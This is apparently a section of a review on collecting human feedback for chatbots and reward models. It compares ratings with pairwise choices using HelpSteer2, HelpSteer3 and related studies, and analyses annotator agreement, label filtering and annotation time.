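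*JudgmentBench* recommends pairwise choices as the default for legal evaluations, and rubrics where a developer needs to know what is wrong with a response. For chatbot responses, a rubric is worth the extra time if a missing fact or an invented citation would make the response unacceptable. To pick the better of two acceptable drafts, a developer would do better to ask annotators to choose between them, with drafts of similar length where possible. Before paying annotators to apply a rubric to such pairs, it is worth scoring a small sample and counting how many criteria ever give the two responses different points.

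## Chatbot responses given both ratings and preferences

No attorney in *JudgmentBench* gave both ratings and preferences on the same task. The annotators of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of everyday chatbot prompts, gave both for every pair of responses, one straight after the other, and their ratings and preferences matched closely. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and preferences from separate groups of crowd workers, and the two sets of labels disagreed on most pairs. Much of the difference between the HelpSteer2 and *Peering Through Preferences* results comes from how each team collected and processed its labels.

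### Five ratings, then a choice

Most HelpSteer2 prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues left out prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators were not expected to judge them. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models, which ranged from 8 to 340 billion parameters. The average response was about 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words.

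Three to five annotators worked on each pair independently. Each rated both responses in turn on the five attributes, because an early analysis had suggested that rating them together gave better calibrated scores. The annotator then chose one of six preference options and wrote a short justification. The team coded the options from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the justifications, and it classified 78% as discussing helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity.

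As in PPAINT, annotators gave ratings before making choices, so the choices are not independent of the ratings. An annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to choose the one rated 2. HelpSteer2 therefore can't show how well annotators would have chosen without rating first.

### Agreement on each attribute

The table gives the weighted kappa for each attribute at three stages, and the standard deviation of the final scores.

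| Attribute | First round | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | Final dataset | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |

Annotators agreed least on complexity and coherence, where the final kappa is little more than half that for helpfulness. Bunched scores lower kappa, so the lower values don't mean that annotators' scores were further apart. A rough estimate from the kappas and standard deviations puts the typical gap between two annotators at a little under one point for both coherence and helpfulness. A gap of that size makes most differences in coherence hard to detect, but only some of those in helpfulness.

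Several changes contributed to the large improvement after the first round. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and kept only the three annotations of each response that were closest to each other, and the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. The gain therefore reflects both better annotation and the selection of annotations and annotators that agreed.

In the last step, the team only filtered the data, removing pairs if the helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points. This mainly raised agreement on helpfulness, where kappa rose by 0.085, and on correctness, which closely follows helpfulness, where it rose by 0.078. Kappa rose by only 0.012 for verbosity and 0.011 for complexity.

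### How filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878

Wang and colleagues filtered the choices in a similar way. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. They then averaged the three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and removed pairs with a result of zero, such as a pair labeled −1, −1 and 1.

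To see how much of the resulting agreement comes from the filter, suppose three annotators pick from the six steps at random. Of the 216 possible combinations of labels, 60 span two points or less. Among those 60, kappa is between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on whether −1 and 1 count as one step apart or two.

| Stage | Kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference | Kappa for random labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 0 |
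| Three closest labels, spanning two points at most | 0.843 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Averages of zero removed | 0.878 | 0.77–0.86 |

Annotators who ignored the responses would therefore have reached almost the same kappa after filtering, but they would have lost far more pairs. The limit on the span removes 72% of random triples but removed only 10% of the real pairs. The share of pairs that a filter removes is better evidence of the annotators' reliability than the kappa of the remaining pairs.

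The filters also ensure that all three labels for each remaining pair have the same winner. Labels with opposite signs can pass the two-point limit only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of three such labels averages to zero after rounding, so the filters remove the pair. The 0.878 figure therefore measures only how far annotators agreed on the strength of the preference.

This filtering discards three kinds of information:

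- Minority views. If five annotators give 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, the filter keeps the three 2s and records perfect agreement.
- Disputed pairs, where even the closest three labels are far apart.
- Close pairs, where annotators slightly preferred different responses.

The higher agreement for choices (0.878, compared with 0.791 for helpfulness ratings) doesn't show that choices are more reliable, because the filters affected the two differently. The two-point limit covers half the range of a scale from 0 to 4, but only a third of the range from −3 to 3. With random ratings, the same limit would produce a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for random choices. The ratings data also includes pairs with equal scores, while the choice data excludes every pair that averaged to zero.

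Before filtering, the kappas were much closer, at 0.489 for choices and 0.465 for helpfulness in the first round. Even these are hard to compare, because the 0.465 dates from before the team clarified its guidelines, and a choice involves two responses rather than one.

### Agreement without the filters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the individual annotations, including those NVIDIA had left out of the public dataset. Three of them had also worked on HelpSteer2, so the reanalysis isn't fully independent. They converted each annotator's helpfulness scores into a preference, counting a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant. Across about 12,000 pairs, the weighted kappa was 0.389.

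This figure is 0.10 lower than the 0.489 for unfiltered direct choices, a little more than the gap of 0.07 between the two formats in PPAINT. The comparison is rough because only the induced preferences include ties, and the two calculations may not cover the same pairs. The annotators had also rated both responses before choosing. But the two figures are more useful than 0.878 and 0.791 because both describe the same kind of label before heavy filtering.

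Zhang and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which four annotators chose between responses and could declare a tie. Its kappa was only 0.268. Because MultiPref has different prompts, responses and annotators, this low kappa does not show that ratings work better than choices.

Annotators preferred opposite responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting those where every preference was slight or a tie. Many of these disagreements were strong. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator scored Response 1 two or more points higher, and at least one other did the same for Response 2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

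| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 32% | 20% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 24% | 14% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 22% | 20% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 22% | 14% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 4% | 5% |
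| Two different refusals | 0% | 20% |

Most of these causes are differences in what annotators wanted, not mistakes. The classification is uncertain, since the three researchers who did it agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. But if about a fifth of disagreements come from prompts with more than one reasonable reading, neither ratings nor pairwise comparisons can remove them, and more careful annotators might disagree just as often. Clearer instructions could reduce disagreements over length and format by telling annotators what to prefer.

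The disagreement also disappears when a developer trains a reward model on averaged labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points where their preferences diverged. A language model trained with those rewards would learn to favour one response in a disputed pair almost as strongly as a response that everyone preferred.

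### Preferences between equally rated responses

In the averaged labels, the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90. When annotators slightly preferred one response, its helpfulness score was one point higher in 58% of cases. When they strongly preferred one, its score was three or four points higher in 93% of cases.

Even with a correlation of 0.90, choices can add information, mainly when the scores are equal. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, and Wang and colleagues concluded from this that choices separate responses more finely than a five-point scale. But filtering for the closest labels can also create consistent preferences. If annotators see no difference and flip a coin between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators will all pick the same response 25% of the time.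 With five annotators, at least three will always pick the same response, and the filter keeps those three.

The average of 3.41 annotators per pair implies that about a fifth of the pairs had five annotators. At that rate, coin flips would produce a consistent preference in about 40% of equally rated pairs, not far below the observed 45.5%. This calculation is rough because extra annotators went to pairs with disputed ratings, which may be more or less common among equally rated pairs. The rule of preferring the shorter of two otherwise equal responses would also make consistent choices more likely. The 45.5% is therefore weak evidence by itself that choices capture real differences that ratings miss, and the reward models trained on these choices provide better evidence.

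### Separate workers for each format

Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. The responses averaged under 50 words. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between the two responses in a pair or marked them as equal. Four workers labelled each item. The workers earned $18 an hour, and the annotation cost about $1,000 in total.

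The team combined the labels of three workers per item, then compared the induced preferences with the direct choices:

| | Choice: equal | Choice: Response 1 | Choice: Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: Response 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: Response 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and pairwise preferences gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Given how often each label occurred, about 33% would match by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its results differed for 58% of them.

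Ties account for most of the disagreement. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Some of the ties probably came from rounding. When the team measured agreement among workers, it rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If it did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5.

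Some of the reversals occurred because the two responses were close in quality. The average gap between their ratings was 1.58 points when both formats favored the same response and 1.28 points when they favored different ones. The workers who chose between responses also disagreed with each other more on pairs where the formats gave opposite results.

### Noise or different standards?

We need to know how much workers disagreed within each format before attributing differences between ratings and choices to the format itself. For choices, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker with the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under this scoring, random choices would produce at least 50% agreement, and about 55% if they included ties as often as the majority labels did. For ratings, the fourth worker differed from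 the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on the seven-point scale, which is almost as large as the rating gap between the two responses in many pairs.

Labels this noisy would conflict even if both groups had used the same format. Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. Bansal and colleagues collected new ratings on the same scale from workers who saw both responses together, then converted them into preferences. These preferences disagreed with those from the original ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as ratings and choices disagreed.

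Another explanation, from Bansal and colleagues, is that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses together. That would also fit the second set of ratings. Separating the two explanations would require a new group of workers to repeat one of the original tasks exactly. If their labels disagreed with the first group's on nearly 60% of pairs, the format would explain very little.

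The workers' written explanations suggest that those who rated responses and those who compared them applied somewhat different standards. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response included a blank. The workers who rated the responses judged each against the instructions and penalized Response 2, a rambling story about an orange, more heavily. The workers who compared them had to choose on other grounds, since both failed the main requirement. Two of the three preferred the story, and one of those two called the other response "kind of boring in comparison".

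The abstract claims that people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. The peeling example doesn't fit this pattern, because raters penalized the denser response and workers who compared preferred it. A few examples can show that such a bias is possible, but not which direction is more common. Bansal and colleagues found no bias towards length in either format, as preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. However, human raters gave many responses the top score of 7, which GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely did.

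The feedback format also affected an evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices between responses, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to a prompt. People judged these against responses from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When they rated responses, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points respectively. The paper describes this as each format favouring the model trained on it, but with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point gap under ratings could easily be chance. The results show an advantage for the model trained on choices only when people chose between responses.

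### Why HelpSteer2 looks so much more consistent

A correlation of 0.90 and a disagreement rate of 59.4% are different statistics, so they exaggerate the contrast. HelpSteer2's published figures allow a closer comparison, based on how often each format produced a tie:

| | HelpSteer2 | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tie in both formats | 15% | 13% |
| Tie in ratings only | 12% | 28% |
| Tie in choices only | 7% | 18% |
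| A winner in both formats | 66% | 42% |

In HelpSteer2, about 20% of pairs had a tie in only one format, compared with 45% in the other study. The share of HelpSteer2 pairs with opposite winners in the two formats is unknown, but it must be small for the correlation to reach 0.90.

HelpSteer2's annotators did both tasks in one sitting, which is probably the most important difference between the two studies. They could remember their ratings, and most people would avoid contradicting themselves. In the other study, a different group of workers used each format, so any difference between the groups also counted as a difference between formats.

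Bansal and colleagues' workers also had harder pairs to compare. Alpaca-7B wrote both responses in each pair, so they were likely to be similar in quality, while HelpSteer2 paired responses from different models or people. HelpSteer2's annotators had a written description of each score and went through quality checks. Bansal and colleagues told workers to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness but also to use their own judgment. The HelpSteer2 figures also exclude outlying labels and disputed pairs.

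HelpSteer2 therefore probably overstates how interchangeable ratings and choices are, while Bansal and colleagues' experiment probably understates it. A project that collects ratings from some annotators and choices from others should expect more conflict than HelpSteer2 suggests, especially if its responses all come from one model.

### Reward models trained on ratings, choices or both

Training reward models on both kinds of label tests how useful the labels are without relying on inter-rater agreement. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the HelpSteer2 ratings and choices. They tested these reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have one response marked as better. A reward model is right if it gives that response the higher score.

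They tried three ways of training on choices. The standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only the direction of the preference. The other two also use its strength, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin loss pushes the gap between the rewards to exceed m. The scaled loss makes a "much better" pair count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. If annotators marked a response as much better and the model scores it one point higher, the standard loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss, with m = 3, is 2.13. The margin loss penalizes the model heavily even though it ranks the pair correctly.

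Chat-Hard, in the last column, is the part of RewardBench in which a great response competes with a merely good one.

| Training labels | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices induced from them | 92.9 | 84.2 |
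| Helpfulness ratings, then direct choices | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best one trained on choices scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Models trained on choices without preference strength scored lower, with the largest gap on Chat-Hard. A project training on choices should therefore record how strong each preference is, which probably adds little time.

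Small score differences in the table are weak evidence that one setup is better than another. For each setup, the team tried three learning rates, saved the model at several points during training, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. The model that scored 93.7 dropped to 93.3 when the team retrained it without the 42 prompts (0.4% of the total) that partly overlapped with RewardBench. That drop is larger than the score difference between ratings and choices.

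The ratings and choices covered the same original prompts and responses, but after filtering, the choices provided 6,766 training pairs, about two-thirds as many as the ratings. Choices did about as well with fewer pairs and one label per pair instead of two. Choosing usually takes less time than rating both responses, but these annotators had scored both responses on five attributes before they chose, so nobody knows whether quick choices would have trained an equally good model.

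Training on helpfulness ratings first and direct choices second gave the best results, raising the score to 93.7. The 94.1 figure includes a further step, ExPO, which extends the change in the model's weights beyond the point where training stopped. The team tried nearly 30 settings to find how far to extend it. The difference between 93.0 and 93.7 is therefore the better measure of what the choices added.

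The choices seem to have added new information rather than just more training. When the team replaced them with choices induced from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. The difference was clearer with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs without a reward model. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses to simple requests, the model trained on direct choices scored 40.4 and the one trained on induced choices 32.6. On Arena Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, they scored 52.8 and 47.7, both below the model's score of 55.7 before training.

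The filters were useful for training, even though they inflate kappa. Including the pairs with widely different labels lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the labels for each pair lowered it further to 92.3. These drops are partly to be expected, because every pair in RewardBench has a designated winner, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can recognise that people disagree.

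### HelpSteer3 collected only choices

NVIDIA dropped the attribute ratings in its next dataset, HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses on the same six-step scale and justified each choice in one or two sentences. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, including responses to science questions, programming tasks, and prompts in 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience in software engineering for the programming tasks.

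The weighted kappa was 0.890, but the team again kept the three closest labels and removed pairs with a wide spread. As with HelpSteer2, this filtering could account for most of that figure, so it isn't evidence that specialists agree more than general annotators.

The labels also suggest that annotators can differ in how they use a preference scale, as they do with ratings. Scale AI's annotators most often marked one response as clearly better. Annotators at Translated, the company that handled the multilingual prompts, gave more "slightly better" labels, and their averages clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If training was the cause, the same label would mean different things at the two companies, and the scaled loss would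 give too much weight to the company whose annotators chose stronger labels.

HelpSteer3 has no attribute ratings, so it can't be used to repeat the matched test of 2024. That test also relied on RewardBench, on which the best reward models scored above 95% by 2025. Formatting revealed the answers to some of RewardBench's mathematics questions, because the correct and incorrect responses marked their final results differently. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to harder benchmarks, and a new comparison of ratings and choices would need to do the same.

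## Long answers, where reading takes most of the time

HelpSteer2's annotators had already read both responses and given ten ratings before they chose between the two, so the choice probably took only a few more seconds. Annotators spend most of their time reading when texts are long, and the number of labels affects the cost much less than the reading does.

### Reading time and deciding time

The model of reading and deciding time that explained most of the Mechanical Turk results also applies when each text gets several labels. If an annotator takes r seconds to read a response and s seconds to give each label, rating two responses on k attributes takes 2r + 2ks seconds. Choosing between the two responses takes 2r + s seconds, assuming a choice takes as long as a rating. Once the annotator has read the text, each further label adds only s seconds.

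The table uses invented figures of 8 seconds per label, 5 seconds to read a short text, and 100 seconds to read a long one.

| Labels for a pair of responses | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 18 s | 208 s |
| One overall rating each | 26 s | 216 s |
| Five ratings each | 90 s | 280 s |
| Five ratings each, then a choice | 98 s | 288 s |

Ten ratings take only 35% longer than one choice when the texts are long, compared with five times as long when they are short. Three annotators giving ten ratings each therefore spend about as much total time on long texts as four making one choice each (840 and 832 seconds). One overall rating per response takes just 4% longer than a choice. Comparing saved 27% to 56% of the time with taglines, faces and other quickly viewed items, but it saves almost no time with long texts. It would save even less with professional deliverables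 that take over an hour to judge.

The extra ratings add this little time only if one annotator gives them all in one sitting. If a project split the ten ratings into separate tasks, each requiring its own reading, they would take 1,080 seconds instead of 280. Some labels also take far longer than 8 seconds, because the annotator has to check a claim against a source or search for every mistake.

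### One answer marked, or four compared

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, measured the cost of both kinds of judgment on long answers to factual questions. The questions were ambiguous ones that need some explanation, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two men held the office. A language model, T5-large, wrote the answers from Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers on Mechanical Turk, selected through a qualifying test, saw the passages and a human-written reference answer and did two tasks:

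- Marking: in one answer, highlight anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and anything incorrect or unsupported by the passages. Then mark what information is missing and rewrite the answer to fix every problem.
- Comparing: read four answers to the same question and give a preference or a tie for each of the six possible pairs, without marking errors.

For each question, marking one answer in detail and comparing six pairs of answers each took about 6 minutes and cost about $1.65. About 88% of the pairs had a winner, so each usable comparison took about 70 seconds and cost 31 cents. Marking an answer produced about eight yes-or-no labels (five for parts of sentences, two for whole sentences and one for completeness) and a corrected answer.

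Workers needed the question and passages for both tasks, and the total times were equal, so marking and rewriting one answer must have taken about as long as reading three more answers and making six choices. Marking every error is therefore much more work than adding a rating.

The answers averaged fewer than 100 words, while the passages could run to several hundred, so reading the passages once for four answers saves time in either format. Judging more responses at once reduces the time per pair even when they share no material. In the example with long texts, reading four responses and making six choices takes 448 seconds, or 75 seconds per pair instead of 208. Giving each of the four responses an overall rating would take 432 seconds and order the same six pairs, except for ties.

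Six pairwise choices among four answers give less information than six choices about separate pairs. Each of the four answers appears in three of the choices, so a worker who misreads one answer may get half of the choices wrong.

### Higher agreement on specific errors

Two workers each marked the same answers to 300 questions. The table gives their raw agreement and a rough kappa, calculated from how often each error occurs in the training data.

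| Error | Labelled unit | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.66 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.82 at most |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed less on the pairwise choices than on any of these error types, but they give no agreement figure for the choices. They attribute the difference to the error types' more concrete definitions.

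Most studies, including those of paintings and image captions, found instead that people agreed more when they compared. In those studies, the alternative to comparing was scoring on a scale, and people can disagree about what a 3 means. Here, workers answered a yes-or-no question that came with a definition, and the passages contained the evidence. For example, one answer stated that Arthur Meighen was Canada's prime minister from 1920 to 1926. The passages mention his heavy defeat in the 1921 election, so any careful worker can mark the error.

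Workers choosing between answers must also judge how much each error matters. Suppose one answer gives the wrong dates for Meighen and another gives the right dates but adds two irrelevant sentences. Two workers could agree on every error in both and still prefer different answers, because one worker cares more about accuracy and the other about getting to the point. Translators seem to have had the same difficulty when they weighed a mistranslation against clumsy style.

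The four answers also came from the same model, so many of the pairs were probably close. Agreeing on whether one sentence has an error may be easier than agreeing on how to rank two similar answers. The marks can't be converted into induced preferences, the usual remedy, because workers marked only one answer per question. The result supports concrete questions over overall judgments, but it can't show that attribute ratings on a five-point scale would also beat pairwise choices.

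The reward model trained on preferences predicted the workers' choices 57.2% of the time, while the one for completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous. But a program made the completeness choices, by checking how well each answer covered the same passage sentences as a worker's corrected version. A model can probably learn a fixed rule like this more easily than human preferences, however consistent those are.

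It is more useful to compare what each set of labels achieved for about the same annotation cost. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large once with the three error-specific reward models and once with the preference model, then had workers compare the results on 200 questions. The version trained on error labels was better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer on completeness, where it won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%. The training methods also differed, since the error-specific version received rewards throughout the answer instead of one at the end. Even so, the preference labels showed no advantage on the overall judgment they were meant to capture.

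### Marking passages while choosing

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that extra labels added much less time. Annotators read a source document, a deliberately difficult question about it, and two responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The documents were restaurant and business reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, then chose the better response and briefly explained their choice.

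After the team removed unusually long or short times, the full task took 455 seconds per pair and choosing alone took 419. Highlighting and giving reasons therefore added 36 seconds, or 9%. Both times are long because annotators had a lot to read. They highlighted about 415 words per response, so if their highlights rarely overlapped, the two responses together had more than 800 words. They also had the source document to read.

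The 36 seconds look too short for the work involved. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which would leave less than 4 seconds per passage. Some of the marking probably replaced work they would have done anyway, such as rereading a weak paragraph before deciding. The main text of the paper does not explain how the team timed choices alone, so the people or the questions may also have differed. Marking passages during a careful reading probably adds little time, but the 9% figure is uncertain.

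Translators who marked errors side by side took three times as long as those who only chose the better translation. The first group had to find every error and grade its severity, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark only what stood out. Marking the most noticeable problems takes much less time than marking all of them.

### Are unmatched highlights mistakes?

All four annotators labelled the same 100 items. Their agreement was moderate on the choice, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, and negligible on the exact passages and reasons. The negligible agreement is not necessarily a strong argument against passage-level labels, because two highlights can fail to match for three different reasons.

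First, the highlighted passages averaged about 80 words, so two annotators could easily object to the same claim but highlight different amounts of text around it. The workers who marked errors for Wu and colleagues also rarely agreed on exact boundaries, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a given part of a sentence had a problem. Counting matches by sentence instead of by exact passage would remove most of this effect.

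Annotators can also fail to mark problems that they would acknowledge if someone pointed them out, which is how CH-Wang and colleagues explain the low agreement. If a response has ten weak passages that everyone would criticise and each annotator marks five at random, on average half of one annotator's highlights will have no match in another's, even though they agree about all ten passages.

Highlighting habits differ widely. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators could highlight words while judging summaries. One never did, and another highlighted 509 words. The words that the two most active annotators both highlighted made up 22% of one person's highlights and 56% of the other's. The first had highlighted about two and a half times as many words, so the 22% could not have been higher than 39% even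 if that person had highlighted every word the other did. However, these highlights were a reading aid and did not record likes or dislikes.

The third possibility is that annotators really disagree. A project could test this by showing annotators each other's highlights and asking whether they accept them, which CH-Wang and colleagues did not do. Evidence from translation suggests that annotators overlook errors more often than they disagree about them, since translators reviewing existing error marks mostly added errors missed in the first pass. Annotators may disagree more about matters of taste, such as tone or level of detail.

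Whether omissions do harm depends on how a developer uses the labels. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models to treat unmarked text as free of errors, so every missed error became a wrong label. CH-Wang and colleagues showed the model both the liked and disliked passages but had it rewrite only the disliked ones, one at a time. They treated each new version as better than the one before, so an unmarked problem produced no training pair.

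They count 10.4 training pairs from the full task instead of one, which makes it over nine times faster per pair. They also warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support this. In human comparisons, a model trained on all 1,303 rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, one trained on a sample of 277 rewrites reached 1620, and one trained on 277 ordinary choices reached 1465. Most of the gain over ordinary choices therefore came from the rewriting, and the extra pairs from the same responses added little.

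### Reasons given afterwards

Collecting extra information takes far more time when annotators have to go back to a finished judgment. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators judged pairs of chatbot responses to short conversations, choosing either response or neither. They later watched a replay of their mouse movements and explained their reasoning aloud.

| Mean time per pair | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
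|---|---|---|
| Choice | 56 s | 57 s |
| Spoken reasons | 309 s | 275 s |

Explaining a choice took about five times as long as making it. The recordings covered how annotators had understood the conversation and each response, so they contain much more detail than ticked boxes. But a project that only needs the main reason for a preference can collect it much faster by asking annotators while they still remember the text.

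The choice times may be a little too low for long responses, because He and colleagues removed pauses of more than 30 seconds, and someone reading a long passage without touching the mouse could appear idle. Annotators chose neither response in 44% of harmlessness judgments and 31% of helpfulness judgments, so they spent about 100 seconds per judgment with a winner for harmlessness and 83 for helpfulness.

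Asking annotators to do more can also make the main label less reliable. When Gooding and colleagues had annotators pick the best of five summaries, the average kappa was 0.59. When annotators ranked as many of the top summaries as they wanted, with the highlighting tool available, they took longer and kappa fell to 0.46. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity with the new interface explains part of the drop. Ranking several summaries may explain some of the rest.

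Another set of timings is too weak to use. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports 45.2 seconds for a binary choice and 52.8 for a Likert label. Each group had only five annotators, so one person who took 38 seconds longer than the others would account for the whole gap. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't name the agreement statistic for these two groups. The Likert label also appears to be a preference on a five-point scale, not a rating of a single response. If so, the timings don't compare ratings with pairwise choices.

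### Some attributes take longer to judge

The 8 seconds per label in the worked example is an average and could hide large differences. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people compared 194 pairs of AI-generated images, in separate tasks for overall preference and for eight attributes. Three people judged each pair and could answer "unsure". The last column is the time per answer divided by the share of definite answers.

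| Question: which image is ... | Time per answer | Unsure | Time per definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 52.7 s | 49.5% | 104 s |
| More distorted | 56.1 s | 31.3% | 82 s |
| More chaotic | 24.1 s | 73.9% | 92 s |
| More captivating | 20.2 s | 62.5% | 54 s |
| More photorealistic | 19.4 s | 37.5% | 31 s |
| More disturbing | 19.2 s | 83.2% | 114 s |
| Brighter | 18.4 s | 43.6% | 33 s |
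| More visually compelling | 16.2 s | 63.6% | 45 s |
| Funnier | 12.8 s | 98.6% | 914 s |

People took more than four times as long to judge distortion as humour, probably because they had to inspect each image for flaws. The humour question was quick because usually neither image was funny, so it produced almost no information. A pilot with a few dozen items would reveal such uninformative attributes before a project pays for thousands of labels. Uncertainty was probably higher than usual in this study because the team picked pairs on which two reward models disagreed.

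Labeling all eight attributes took 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as labeling the overall preference. The ratio would be much smaller if the texts were long and one annotator gave every label.

Collins and colleagues also tested whether detailed labels make better reward models. They used about 5,000 images that people had rated for overall quality, and trained one model directly on those ratings. Other models first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as photorealism or whether the image showed the right objects, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better when given the same number of images. Its advantage was larger when given the same budget, assuming every label costs the same.

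That assumption doesn't suit long texts. In the worked example, one rating of a response takes 108 seconds and twelve take 196, less than twice as long. The attribute labels also came from AI models, so the result may reflect poor labels and is weak evidence of what human ratings would have added.

A second experiment replaced the human ratings with a simple rule based on three of the attributes. A model trained on those three did better than one trained on the overall result, and adding other attributes helped little. A model trained only on attributes outside the rule did much worse. Detailed labels are therefore useful if a developer knows which attributes people care about, but developers can seldom be certain of this for real preferences.

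### Ratings that repeat one another

Five attribute ratings provide much less information than five independent ones if they are strongly correlated. This can happen because the attributes themselves are related (an incorrect answer is seldom helpful, for example) or because an annotator who likes a response rates it higher on every attribute, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Suppose a developer averages k ratings into one overall score, and the errors in those ratings have an average correlation of ρ. The average is then only as accurate as the average of

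k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With five ratings and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.1. The formula concerns errors, so it applies to a halo but not to qualities that are linked in reality.

HelpSteer2's figures suggest that annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness were correlated. Weighted kappa was about 0.79 for both attributes, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three annotators. If errors on the two attributes were independent, the correlation between their averages could not exceed about 0.92, even if the two were the same quality. The actual correlation was 0.94. The difference is small and kappa is only a proxy for reliability, but the filtering of labels probably inflated kappa, so the true limit is probably lower than 0.92.

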